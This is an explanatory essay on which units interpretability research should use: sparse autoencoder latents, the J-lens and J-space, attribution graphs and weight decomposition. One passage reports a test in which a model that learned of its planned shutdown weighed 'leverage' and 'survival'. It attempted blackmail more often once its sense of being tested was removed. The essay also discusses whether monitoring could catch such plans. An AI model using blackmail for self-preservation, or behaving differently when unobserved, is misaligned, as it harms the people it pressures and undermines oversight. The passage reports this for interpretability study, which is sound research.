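A direction in activation space is a vector d of length 1 with as many coordinates as the activation vector x. The dot product d · x measures how far x extends along d. Suppose d were a direction in the residual stream that represented a plural subject. Then d · x would be high after "The keys to the cabinet" and low after "The key to the cabinet", and a researcher could make the model more likely to predict "are" by adding a multiple of d to x.

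According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent features as directions like this one. Researchers use the name for a weaker and a stronger claim. The weaker claim is that a linear readout, meaning a dot product followed by a threshold, can recover each feature. Linear probes that read places and dates from a language model's activations support it. The stronger claim also describes how the network builds the whole activation:

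x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_M d_M

Here b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is the fixed direction of one feature, and aᵢ is a non-negative number giving how strongly that feature is present. On any one input, almost all the aᵢ are zero. The number of features, M, can be larger than the number of dimensions, in which case the features are in superposition.

Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, defends only the weaker claim in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He thinks it is naive to picture a model as a collection of separate concepts, each with one direction and one strength. Probes cannot establish whether that picture is correct, because a linear readout can also succeed on information the network arranges differently, such as around a circle.

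### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard equations. For an activation vector x and a dictionary of m latents,

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder f turns x into m nonnegative numbers, one per latent, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each number by its latent's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. The second equation has the same form as the stronger version of the linear representation hypothesis, so a sparse autoencoder assumes that version and cannot test it.

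Training adjusts the matrices to make the following loss small:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x)) + αL_aux

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which forces the latents to preserve the information in x. It would be useless on its own, because the autoencoder could reconstruct x perfectly by giving every coordinate two latents, one for positive values and one for negative values, which would teach us nothing.

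The second term prevents this by penalising the use of many latents at once. The most direct penalty would be the number of active latents, but a count changes in jumps, so it provides no gradient for training. Early autoencoders were therefore trained with a penalty on the sum of the latents' activations. This pushed all the activations towards zero, which harmed the reconstruction. Training could also reduce the penalty without using fewer latents, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate. Researchers ruled out this compensation by fixing each direction's length at 1. Raising λ, the weight on the penalty, gives fewer active latents but a worse reconstruction.

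Only some designs use the third term, the auxiliary loss. Training often leaves dead latents, which never fire, and this loss pushes them to reconstruct what the other latents missed. It is common in TopK autoencoders, which drop the sparsity penalty and keep only the k largest activations on each input. JumpReLU autoencoders instead learn a threshold for each latent and set any activation below it to zero.

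### Completeness and the size of the dictionary

The researcher has to choose the dictionary size, m, and different sizes produce different latents. For example, Bricken and colleagues found one latent for Base64 text in a small dictionary, but three in a larger one, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. If larger dictionaries only split latents in this way, a small dictionary would be a less detailed version of a large one.

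Leask and colleagues tested this with a method they call stitching. They used eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, and two trained on Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768. They added the contribution of one latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller autoencoder's reconstruction and measured the error. A drop in error meant the latent supplied information the smaller dictionary lacked, while a rise meant the smaller dictionary already had that information and stitching added it twice.

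Trying every combination would have taken too much computation, so they sorted the latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In GPT-2, latents whose closest match in the smaller dictionary scored below 0.7 tended to reduce the error. By this criterion, 657 of the 1,536 latents (about 43%) in the second-smallest dictionary were new. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches among the 768 latents in the smallest dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3.

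The remaining latents had counterparts, so the researchers swapped them in for those counterparts. By adding the new latents and swapping the others, they moved in steps from 768 latents to 12,288, and both operations improved the reconstruction on average. The smaller dictionaries were therefore missing some features altogether. There is also no sign that a larger dictionary would be complete, since the average error fell from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.21 with 49,152, and then to 1.14 when the dictionary doubled again.

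### Taking "Einstein" apart

Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one, which splitting does not explain. Leask and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity penalty. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction. Six latents would describe it correctly, and a blue square would activate two of them. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the activations sum to 2. A "blue square" latent pointing halfway between them could reproduce the same vector with one activation of 1.41. The penalty is lower whether it counts active latents or sums their activations, so an autoencoder with enough latents will tend to learn the nine combinations instead of the six real features.

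To look for such combinations, they trained a second sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It was trained to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions in one GPT-2 dictionary from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for rugby split into sports, Ireland, words starting with "R", and a few others.

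To check that such decompositions made sense, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also closely resembled latents from ordinary autoencoders of about the same size, so entries in the large dictionary seem to be at least partly compounds of entries in a small one.

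However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the "Einstein" latent may contain something specific to Einstein that no mixture of general concepts supplies. The meta-SAE also has its own sparsity constraint, which could lead it to form compounds too. So although the experiment shows that many latents aren't atomic, the meta-latents may not be atomic either. Leask and colleagues do not claim to have found canonical units, which would be unique, complete and atomic, and are unsure whether any exist. They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that works best for the task.

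### Different seeds, different features

A dictionary of fixed size could still be the right one for its level of detail, in which case repeating the training should produce the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the starting weights.

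Latents come in no particular order, so the researchers first had to pair them up. An algorithm found the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. On Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of about 32,000 latents were shared. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, only 30% were.

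The similarities fell into two clumps, one high and one low, so the threshold of 0.7 is less arbitrary than it may look. Pairing each latent with its nearest neighbour, without requiring a one-to-one matching, gave almost the same share. Not all the unshared latents were noise. For example, one run on Pythia had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An automated test scored its description 0.87 out of 1, but the latent's partner in the other run was unrelated.

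An innocent explanation is that the network has many more features than the dictionary has room for, and each run learns a different selection. If the selection were random, larger dictionaries should overlap more, but Paulo and Belrose found that they overlap less. The explanation could still hold if every run learns the same common features and the runs differ only in which of the many rare ones they learn. But when Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in an average run still appeared in no other run. Whatever the explanation, the lack of a deception latent in a dictionary is very weak evidence that the network has no feature for deception.

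Older autoencoders, which penalise the sum of activations, were more stable across seeds than TopK autoencoders, even at the same sparsity. Longer training also increased the overlap between seeds. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

### Tests of usefulness

A dictionary that isn't canonical could still be a good tool, but Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reviews three comparisons from 2025 in which simpler methods did better.

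*AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tested steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Latents did worse than simply prompting the model for the behaviour, and worse than the difference in means, which is the average activation on texts that contain a concept minus the average on texts that don't. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained classifiers on latents and compared them with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on the original activations. Logistic regression did better even when labelled examples were scarce, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data, which are conditions where one might expect a ready-made dictionary to help. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure on a safety-related classification task and made sparse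 autoencoders a lower priority.

According to Chanin's review, Korznikov and colleagues found in 2026 that random features matched trained autoencoders on automated descriptions, classification and editing. This result is more worrying than autoencoders losing to a supervised method, which might only mean that labels are valuable. If a dictionary does no better than random features, its good scores on those tests are no evidence that training found anything.

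Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for comparing autoencoders. He checked whether six of its measures gave repeatable scores, whether those scores rose during training, and whether they tracked quality when the right answer was known.

For the last question he used synthetic activations, which a program builds by adding up directions from a known list of 16,384. He trained 35 autoencoders with five different designs on these data, and also built a perfect one by hand. A measure called spurious correlation removal ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. It tests how much removing the latents for gender, for example, reduces the bias of a deliberately biased classifier, such as one whose training examples of doctors were all men. Another measure, targeted probe perturbation, tests whether removing latents can damage one classifier without damaging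 related ones. At its standard setting, its scores had essentially no correlation with how well the autoencoders had recovered the true directions. On a real language model, with 500 latents removed, scores on both measures fell as training went on, as though an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one.

The best measure trains classifiers on a few latents across 113 datasets. When it was repeated on the same autoencoder, its scores varied by only about 0.2%. It distinguished very different designs but distinguished close variants poorly. Chanin trained four versions of one design from three seeds each, and on several of the other measures, a different version scored best for each seed.

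The audit weakens many claims that one autoencoder is slightly better than another, but it doesn't overturn the negative results of 2025, which came from direct comparisons with other methods. Most of Chanin's evidence from real activations comes from one model, Gemma 2 2B, and he could not check two of the measures on the synthetic data because they require real language. The synthetic data were also built to satisfy the linear representation hypothesis, which favors sparse autoencoders. Even so, the directions the trained autoencoders learned had an average similarity of only 0.56 to 0.79 with the true directions they best matched.

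### Reasons to keep using the dictionaries

The main reply to these results is that a dictionary can find concepts nobody was looking for, while a classifier finds only a concept that someone has already thought of and labelled. Goodfire's predictive data debugging, which Balsam describes in The Cognitive Revolution, is an example. Before finetuning a model, researchers run the new data through it and look for unexpected concepts that become active, since training may strengthen them. They then trace each concept back to the examples responsible. This reply is persuasive for exploration, where a partial list of concepts is better than none, but it doesn't help someone who needs assurance that the list is complete.

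Another reply is that the early designs were poor and later ones are better. TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders avoid the shrunken activations of the original design, and Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn nested dictionaries of several sizes, are meant to stop general latents from breaking up. The evidence for steady improvement is mixed. Switching to TopK made dictionaries less stable across seeds, and Chanin's audit implies that the usual tests could fail to detect a real but modest gain, or show one that isn't there.

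Defenders can also point to later uses of latents. Goodfire has put classifiers built on latents into production with Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, to detect personal information. Researchers also use latents to check other methods, as Anthropic did in its work on the J-space.

### Features with more than one dimension

A latent has one direction and one strength. The days of the week are the standard example of a property that does not fit this format. Leask and colleagues cite work on GPT-2 by Engels and colleagues, who used a cluster of latents to reconstruct the activations for weekday names and found that the reconstructions form a circle.

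Let Monday be day 0 and Sunday day 6. An idealised version of the circle puts day k at

(cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7))

Moving forward one day is then a rotation of about 51 degrees from any day, and seven steps return to the start. Balsam says that a chain of separate rules for getting from each day to the next would be "spaghetti code", and that an efficient learner would use a wheel.

The circle contradicts the stronger version of the linear representation hypothesis, because the days are not separate directions that the network turns on and off. It is compatible with the weaker version, because the dot product of Monday's point with itself is 1 and with either neighbouring day 0.62, so a readout with a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday alone. A sparse autoencoder can give each day its own latent and reconstruct every point well, but a researcher would have to examine the seven latents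 as a group to notice that the days have an order. Paulo and Belrose suggest that curved shapes may also explain some of the disagreement between seeds, since straight lines can approximate a curve in many ways.

The shape matters for steering. A common way to change Monday into Friday is to subtract Monday's point from Friday's and add the resulting vector. This works at full strength, but at half strength the result is only 0.22 of the way from the centre of the circle to its edge, where no day lies. At double strength, it is almost three times as far from the centre as any real day. Adding the same vector to Wednesday should give Sunday, four days later, but the result is more than twice as far from the centre as any real day. Rotating the activation along the curve avoids these problems.

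Balsam believes this is why users of an earlier Goodfire demonstration had to search for a "sweet spot" between too little steering, which did nothing, and too much, which produced gibberish. He reports that following the curve lets Goodfire control properties that are otherwise hard to change, including the number of blades in a propeller-shaped protein. He also says that language models represent emotions on a wheel whose axes are pleasantness and intensity, as psychologists do.

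Goodfire's block-sparse featurizer is an attempt to find such units automatically. It keeps the sparse autoencoder's overall plan but replaces the single number for each latent with a short list of numbers:

x̂ = b + B₁z₁ + B₂z₂ + … + B_G z_G

Each zᵢ is now a small vector, each Bᵢ is a matrix whose columns span a subspace of a few dimensions, and only a few of the blocks are active on any input. One block could represent the whole circle of days of the week. In vision models, according to Balsam, a block for rabbits represents the ears in one region and the face in another. A block for a walking wolf traces a path that follows the animal's movements.

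These examples come from a company describing its own method, and it gives no measurements of how often the blocks make sense. The old problem of uniqueness also remains, now within each block. Because Bᵢ can undo any rotation of zᵢ, a block's axes have no meaning of their own, and only the subspace could be a natural unit. The researcher must also choose how many dimensions to allow. Too few split the circle into pieces, while too many could let unrelated features share a block, which would be polysemanticity on a larger scale.

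### The J-lens

Another way to choose directions is to start from the words a model can produce. In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic published the J-lens, the method that Shone and Dunlap later used to read neurons' output vectors. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, define it with a Jacobian, which is a table of how much each coordinate of one vector changes when each coordinate of another changes slightly. Let h_ℓ,t be the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. Then

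J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where the average runs over 1,000 prompts, all positions t in them, and all positions t′ from t onwards. To read an activation, the researchers apply

scores = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The matrix J_ℓ maps the activation to the last layer in one step, norm rescales it, and the model's own matrix W_U converts the final residual stream into a score for each token. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging removes whatever is peculiar to one prompt. The older logit lens leaves out J_ℓ, which in effect assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates, and it works less well in earlier layers.

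Each token therefore has its own direction at each layer, which is a row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. These directions don't depend on the random seed of a second network. Each is also already labeled with its token, whereas someone has to work out what a sparse autoencoder's latents mean. But a concept that takes several tokens to name, such as "prompt injection", shows up only in pieces, and the researchers can't make sense of some readouts.

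The J-space is the set of points formed by adding positive amounts of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. Despite the name, it isn't a subspace, because the sum of two such points might need 50 vectors. The limit is necessary because the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. Without it, there would be many ways to write any activation, and the J-space might include everything. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in activations at any layer, and its contents look meaningful only from about a third of the way through the model until shortly before the output.

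### What the J-space does

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the J-lens readout at intermediate layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's components along "spider" and "ant" and left everything else unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, similar swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

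The J-lens selects directions for their effect on the output, so we should expect changing them to change the output. Swapping out "spider" might change the answer only because the "spider" vector contains some of the "8" vector. To test this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer. The intermediate swap took effect in earlier layers, before the model had computed the answer.

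The researchers also built a direction for each hidden concept without using the J-lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside held only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 trials. Swapping the part outside changed the answer in 28%. That fell to 6% when they held the relevant J-lens components at their original values, so most of the outside part's effect had passed through the J-space at a later layer. This is much better evidence than a readout alone, because it shows that a small, identifiable part of the representation has most of the effect on the answer.

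The effect is selective. After the model read a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer about the passage's language and made it name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on multi-step questions to nearly zero but barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification. The researchers compare the J-space to the global workspace, which one theory of human consciousness describes as a shared store of information that many specialised brain processes can use.

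Gurnee and colleagues used sparse autoencoders as a partial check. Only a small fraction of latents had directions aligned with the J-space, and the others mostly concerned syntax and bookkeeping. The MLP layers amplified the aligned latents more than the other latents, and some layers amplified them even more than the J-lens vectors. The researchers think these latents may be closer to the model's real workspace than directions restricted to single tokens.

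The individual J-lens vectors may not be atomic either. About 25 are active at once, but in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out that several of these can be facets of one object or scene. An experiment with word lists supports this. When the model read a list of animals, the readout contained dozens of animal words at once, including some the model had not yet read. When the listed words were unrelated, only about six were present. Neel Nanda, who also wrote a commentary in the collection, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, so they do not rest only on Anthropic's models.

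### The weak and the strong claim

The weak claim for the J-space is that reading it can reveal reasoning a model does not put into words. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and was planning to shut the model down. Before the model had written anything, the readout included "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for words that indicated a test, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The model still refused in most runs, usually on ethical grounds, but the directions had clearly affected its behaviour.

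The strong claim is that every sophisticated plan must pass through the J-space, so monitoring it would be enough. Gurnee and colleagues decline to make this claim. Balsam accepts the weak claim but rejects the strong one, because models use all kinds of circuitry and no simple subspace captures all of it.

One of the paper's experiments shows that the lens can miss information the model is using. The model continued a text whose lines all had about the same width, which requires counting characters. It broke the lines in the right places, yet no numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties had no effect. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model had used the count both times, but the count entered the J-space only when the researchers asked about it. A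 harmful behaviour that training had made equally routine might never appear there.

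## Circuits and parameter components as the unit

When the model in the line-breaking experiment started a new line, some part of the network had counted the characters and some part had used the count to decide to break the line. Even a complete list of features would not explain how the network produces one feature from another. To explain that, researchers need a unit of computation. Some use circuits, which are subgraphs of a network's computation, and others split the weights into components.

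Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. From the texts that activated one learned latent, they took it to represent sums ending in 5. Plots of its activity over 10,000 addition problems showed that it responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. The two descriptions sound close, but they belong to different steps of the calculation. Suppose a unit adds a contribution p(a) from the first number to a contribution q(b) from the second, and fires if the total is positive. Whatever p and q are,

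[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

If the unit fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the unit must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. Units like this can't go directly from two digits to their sum. In Haiku, latents for particular pairs of digits provide the intermediate step. Someone who had labelled them all "sum ends in 5" would have missed how the model adds.

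### How researchers find a circuit

To look for a circuit, a researcher represents the network as a graph. The nodes are parts of the network, such as attention heads, neurons or latents, and an arrow connects two nodes wherever one's output feeds into the other. The researcher then measures how much each node or arrow affects some behaviour, usually by activation patching. They prune those with little effect and test whether the remaining subgraph still produces the behaviour.

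Ameisen and colleagues use the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Even a transformer with two layers and no MLPs can predict "Sally" here. A researcher could treat the attention heads as nodes and run the model on a second prompt, with the first "Aunt" changed to "Cousin". They would then rerun the original prompt, replacing one head's output at a time with its output on the changed prompt, and note which replacements make "Sally" less likely. In the standard account, a head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, which marks "Sally" as following "Aunt". At the final "Aunt", an induction head in the second layer finds the marked position and copies "Sally" from it. To test this circuit, the researcher replaces the outputs of all the other heads and checks whether the model still predicts "Sally".

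Algorithms such as ACDC (2023) automate the search for circuits. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, point out that such methods need someone to define the task beforehand, so they can explain a known behaviour but won't reveal an unsuspected one.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of nodes. In Arora and colleagues' work on subject-verb agreement, circuits became about 100 times smaller when the nodes were neurons instead of coordinates of the MLP's output. Ameisen and colleagues' method uses latents as nodes. When they applied it to the "Aunt Sally" prompt in Haiku, the graph connected the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction and left out the interesting part, the match between the two "Aunts". They concede that older methods did better here.

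### Attribution graphs

The latents in that method come from a transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it reads an MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output, so its latents stand in for a step of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ,

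a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here a_ℓ lists the activations of the latents at layer ℓ, E_ℓ and the D matrices are learned weights, and ŷ_ℓ approximates the MLP's output.

Replacing all the MLPs with these approximations gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, a replacement with 10 million latents predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of prompts, chosen so that the original was right but not very confident. That is not good enough to explain any particular prompt, so the researchers build a local version for each one. They add back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer, as an error term, and fix the attention patterns and the normalisation at their values from the original run. The local version then gives exactly the same output as the original model, but this is not evidence that the explanation is good,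 because the error terms would make up the difference however bad the transcoder was.

The nodes of an attribution graph are the active latents, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the possible outputs. An arrow from node s to node t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is the strength of the direct connection through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns. The arrows into a latent add up to its activation before thresholding. Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in, since the replacement model can't explain them.

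A short prompt can give a graph with millions of arrows. For pruning, the researchers drop the signs of the weights, scale the arrows into each node so that they sum to 1, and add up the strength of all paths:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

In a hypothetical example, if "Dallas" supplied 0.6 of the input to "Texas" and "Texas" supplied 0.5 of the input to "Austin", the path through Texas would contribute 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Pruning then removes nodes with little total influence on the output, and researchers choose how much to prune. The completeness score is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that the graph accounts for. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting kept 55 nodes and scored 0.70, while a setting that pruned less kept 236 nodes and scored 0.87.

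### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million latents. One of their prompts asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and Haiku answers "Austin". Haiku might have worked out the state first or memorised a similar sentence. The researchers sorted the latents in the graph into groups by hand. A "Dallas" group fed a "Texas" group, a "capital" group fed a "say a capital" group, and both routes led to "say Austin". The graph also contained signs of a shortcut alongside these steps.

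The researchers then intervened on Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" latents weakened the "Texas" latents but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital. When the researchers suppressed "Texas" and activated California latents taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They had fixed the groups and their labels before running these tests. The results are good evidence that Haiku uses an intermediate step for the state, although the groups are the researchers' own simplification and the tests checked only whole groups, not individual latents.

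Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that the published cases are successes that capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Many of the failures involve attention. Haiku answered B to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, and the graph traced this to latents marking B as the correct answer without showing how the model identified it. In the graph for a malware request with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its cause. The graphs also show only active latents, so they can miss explanations that depend on a latent being switched off. For example, familiar names suppress Haiku's latents for being unable to answer. The researchers found these latents by comparing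 prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin.

A replacement model could also produce the right output through different computations from the original model's. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Short paths through a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long ones.

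They also compared graphs built from ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, with graphs built from cross-layer transcoders. The average path from prompt to output had 3.7 steps with ordinary transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones. In one comparison, the prompt's tokens accounted for 61% of the influence on the output in the cross-layer graph and 37% in the ordinary one, with error terms accounting for the rest. Graphs with shorter paths are easier to read but can hide real steps. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, along which Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph merged the chain into latents in the first layer and no longer showed the reinforcement.

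Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did substantially worse than either kind of transcoder on reconstruction, sparsity and automated interpretability scores. This doesn't necessarily contradict Arora and colleagues, who kept the neurons with the largest effect on one behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues tested on general text and kept the neurons whose activations passed a threshold.

### Splitting the weights

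A transcoder is a different network from the one it imitates, and it may imitate the outputs without sharing the mechanism. Parameter decomposition avoids a substitute network by dividing up the original weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the idea at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They list all the weights of a network as one long vector θ and write it as a sum:

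θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each parameter component P is a vector with as many entries as the network's parameter vector θ, so it can include weights from several layers. One suggested example is the network's knowledge that the sky is blue, which might be a single component even if it is scattered over many neurons. Removing that component should change the output only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

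They require the components to add up to the original weights, which they call faithfulness (a narrower meaning than usual). As few components as possible should be necessary for any one input, and each component should be simple. All three requirements are necessary. Without simplicity, the whole network could count as a single component. Without the limit on how many components an input uses, each individual weight could be a component. Without the requirement that the components add up to the original weights, one could invent a small new network for each input.

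Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), turns the requirements into three losses:

L_faithfulness = mean squared error between θ and P₁ + … + P_C

L_minimality = D(f(x; θ), f(x; κ(x)))

L_simplicity = Σ |λ|^p, with p between 0 and 1

For each input x, gradients estimate how much each component contributes to the output. κ(x) is the sum of the few components that contribute most, and D measures how much the output computed with κ(x) differs from the output computed with all the weights. λ denotes the singular values of the weight matrices in the active components. The third loss favours simple components, whose matrices have few nonzero singular values and so read from and write to few directions.

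APD's main test was the toy model of superposition, which squeezes several features into fewer dimensions and then recovers them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The three arrows 120 degrees apart show what a correct answer looks like. Put them in the columns of W and set b to zero:

W = [1, −0.5, −0.5; 0, 0.87, −0.87]

Let P₁ contain the first column of W and zeros elsewhere, and define P₂ and P₃ likewise for the other two columns, so that the three add up to W. If only the first feature is active, the whole model computes ReLU(1, −0.5, −0.5) = (1, 0, 0). P₁ alone gives the same output, so the other components are unnecessary on this input. Splitting W by rows, one for each hidden dimension, would fail because the model needs both rows to recover the second or third feature at full strength. When Braun and colleagues ran APD on a trained model of this kind, it found one component for each feature,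 with a small error. It also recovered the known mechanisms in a model that computes more functions than it has neurons, and in a version whose functions span several layers.

### Random and adversarial tests

Components as large as the network take up too much memory for anything but toy models. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), a 2025 successor by several of the same researchers, uses smaller pieces, which later work calls subcomponents. It splits each weight matrix separately:

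W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

A subcomponent measures how far an activation extends along v and writes that amount along u. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Subcomponents from different matrices can later be grouped into a full component.

SPD also replaces the gradient estimates with importances predicted by an auxiliary network, which gives every subcomponent a value g between 0 and 1 at every token. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the model's output. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays fully on. One with g = 0 can take any value from fully off to fully on, so the output should stay the same across that whole range. A further penalty pushes the importances down.

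*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) explains why switching off all the unimportant pieces at once, though simpler, is too easy a test. Two pieces might cancel each other out, so that removing both changes nothing while removing one changes the output. Worse, one could invent a separate piece for every training input that gives the right answer on that input, and add one leftover piece to make the total equal the original weights. This decomposition would be a lookup table with no connection to how the network works, and leaving random combinations of the other pieces on would ruin its outputs.

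Trying random combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents may still miss the most damaging one, so Bushnaq and colleagues, whose core team is mostly at Goodfire, added an adversary that searches for it. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs, to make it less likely that one subcomponent performs several functions.

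### The largest model so far

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that translate tokens to and from vectors. In July 2026 Vigouroux and Sharkey described it as the largest model with a full decomposition. They think decomposing frontier models would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude.

About 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents ended up in use, around 205 of them at each token. Running the model on only the important ones raised its average prediction error from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff for importance. The original model had errors that high after only 8–12% of its training, which suggests that the selected subcomponents leave out much of what the model learned late in training.

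VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents (by a stricter count than the one that gave 10,000) even when the number available varied by a factor of eight, while the number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. This removes one arbitrary choice that is a problem for sparse autoencoders. But the result still isn't unique, since full decompositions from different random seeds had average best-match similarities of only about 0.5, where 1 means identical.

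The clearest gain is in attention, which attribution graphs take as given. If one ignores the model's encoding of position, the score that decides how much position t attends to position s is a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

score = Σ (v_c · x_t)(u_c · u_c′)(v_c′ · x_s)

where c runs over the subcomponents of the query matrix and c′ over those of the key matrix. One term responds when the current word is a form of "to be" and an earlier word is "it" or "there", as in "it is". Another is responsible for attention to recent tokens. It works in several heads at once, and when the researchers removed it, attention to the recent past collapsed in all the heads that had paid it. A researcher who took single heads as nodes would have found one strong "previous token head" and several weaker ones, and would not have seen that they share a mechanism.

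### Are weights a better unit than activations?

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, argues that methods that decompose activations tend to find features of the activations rather than features the model uses in its computations. Inputs have their own statistical structure, and some of it will show up in the activations whether or not later layers use it.

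The colours and shapes from the previous section illustrate the problem. Suppose the activations for a blue square are the sum of a "blue" direction and a "square" direction. In one network, the next layer reads the colour and the shape separately. In another, it has a detector for each of the nine combinations. Both networks could have identical activations at this layer, so those activations wouldn't show whether to list six features or nine, but the next layer's weights would.

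This is a sound objection to studying one layer's activations in isolation, but it is less damaging to interpretability as researchers usually practise it. In the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, its defender agrees that the argument is not decisive. Several methods use more than activations alone. Patching a direction tests whether later layers use it, transcoders learn a mapping from input to output, and the J-lens starts from effects on the output.

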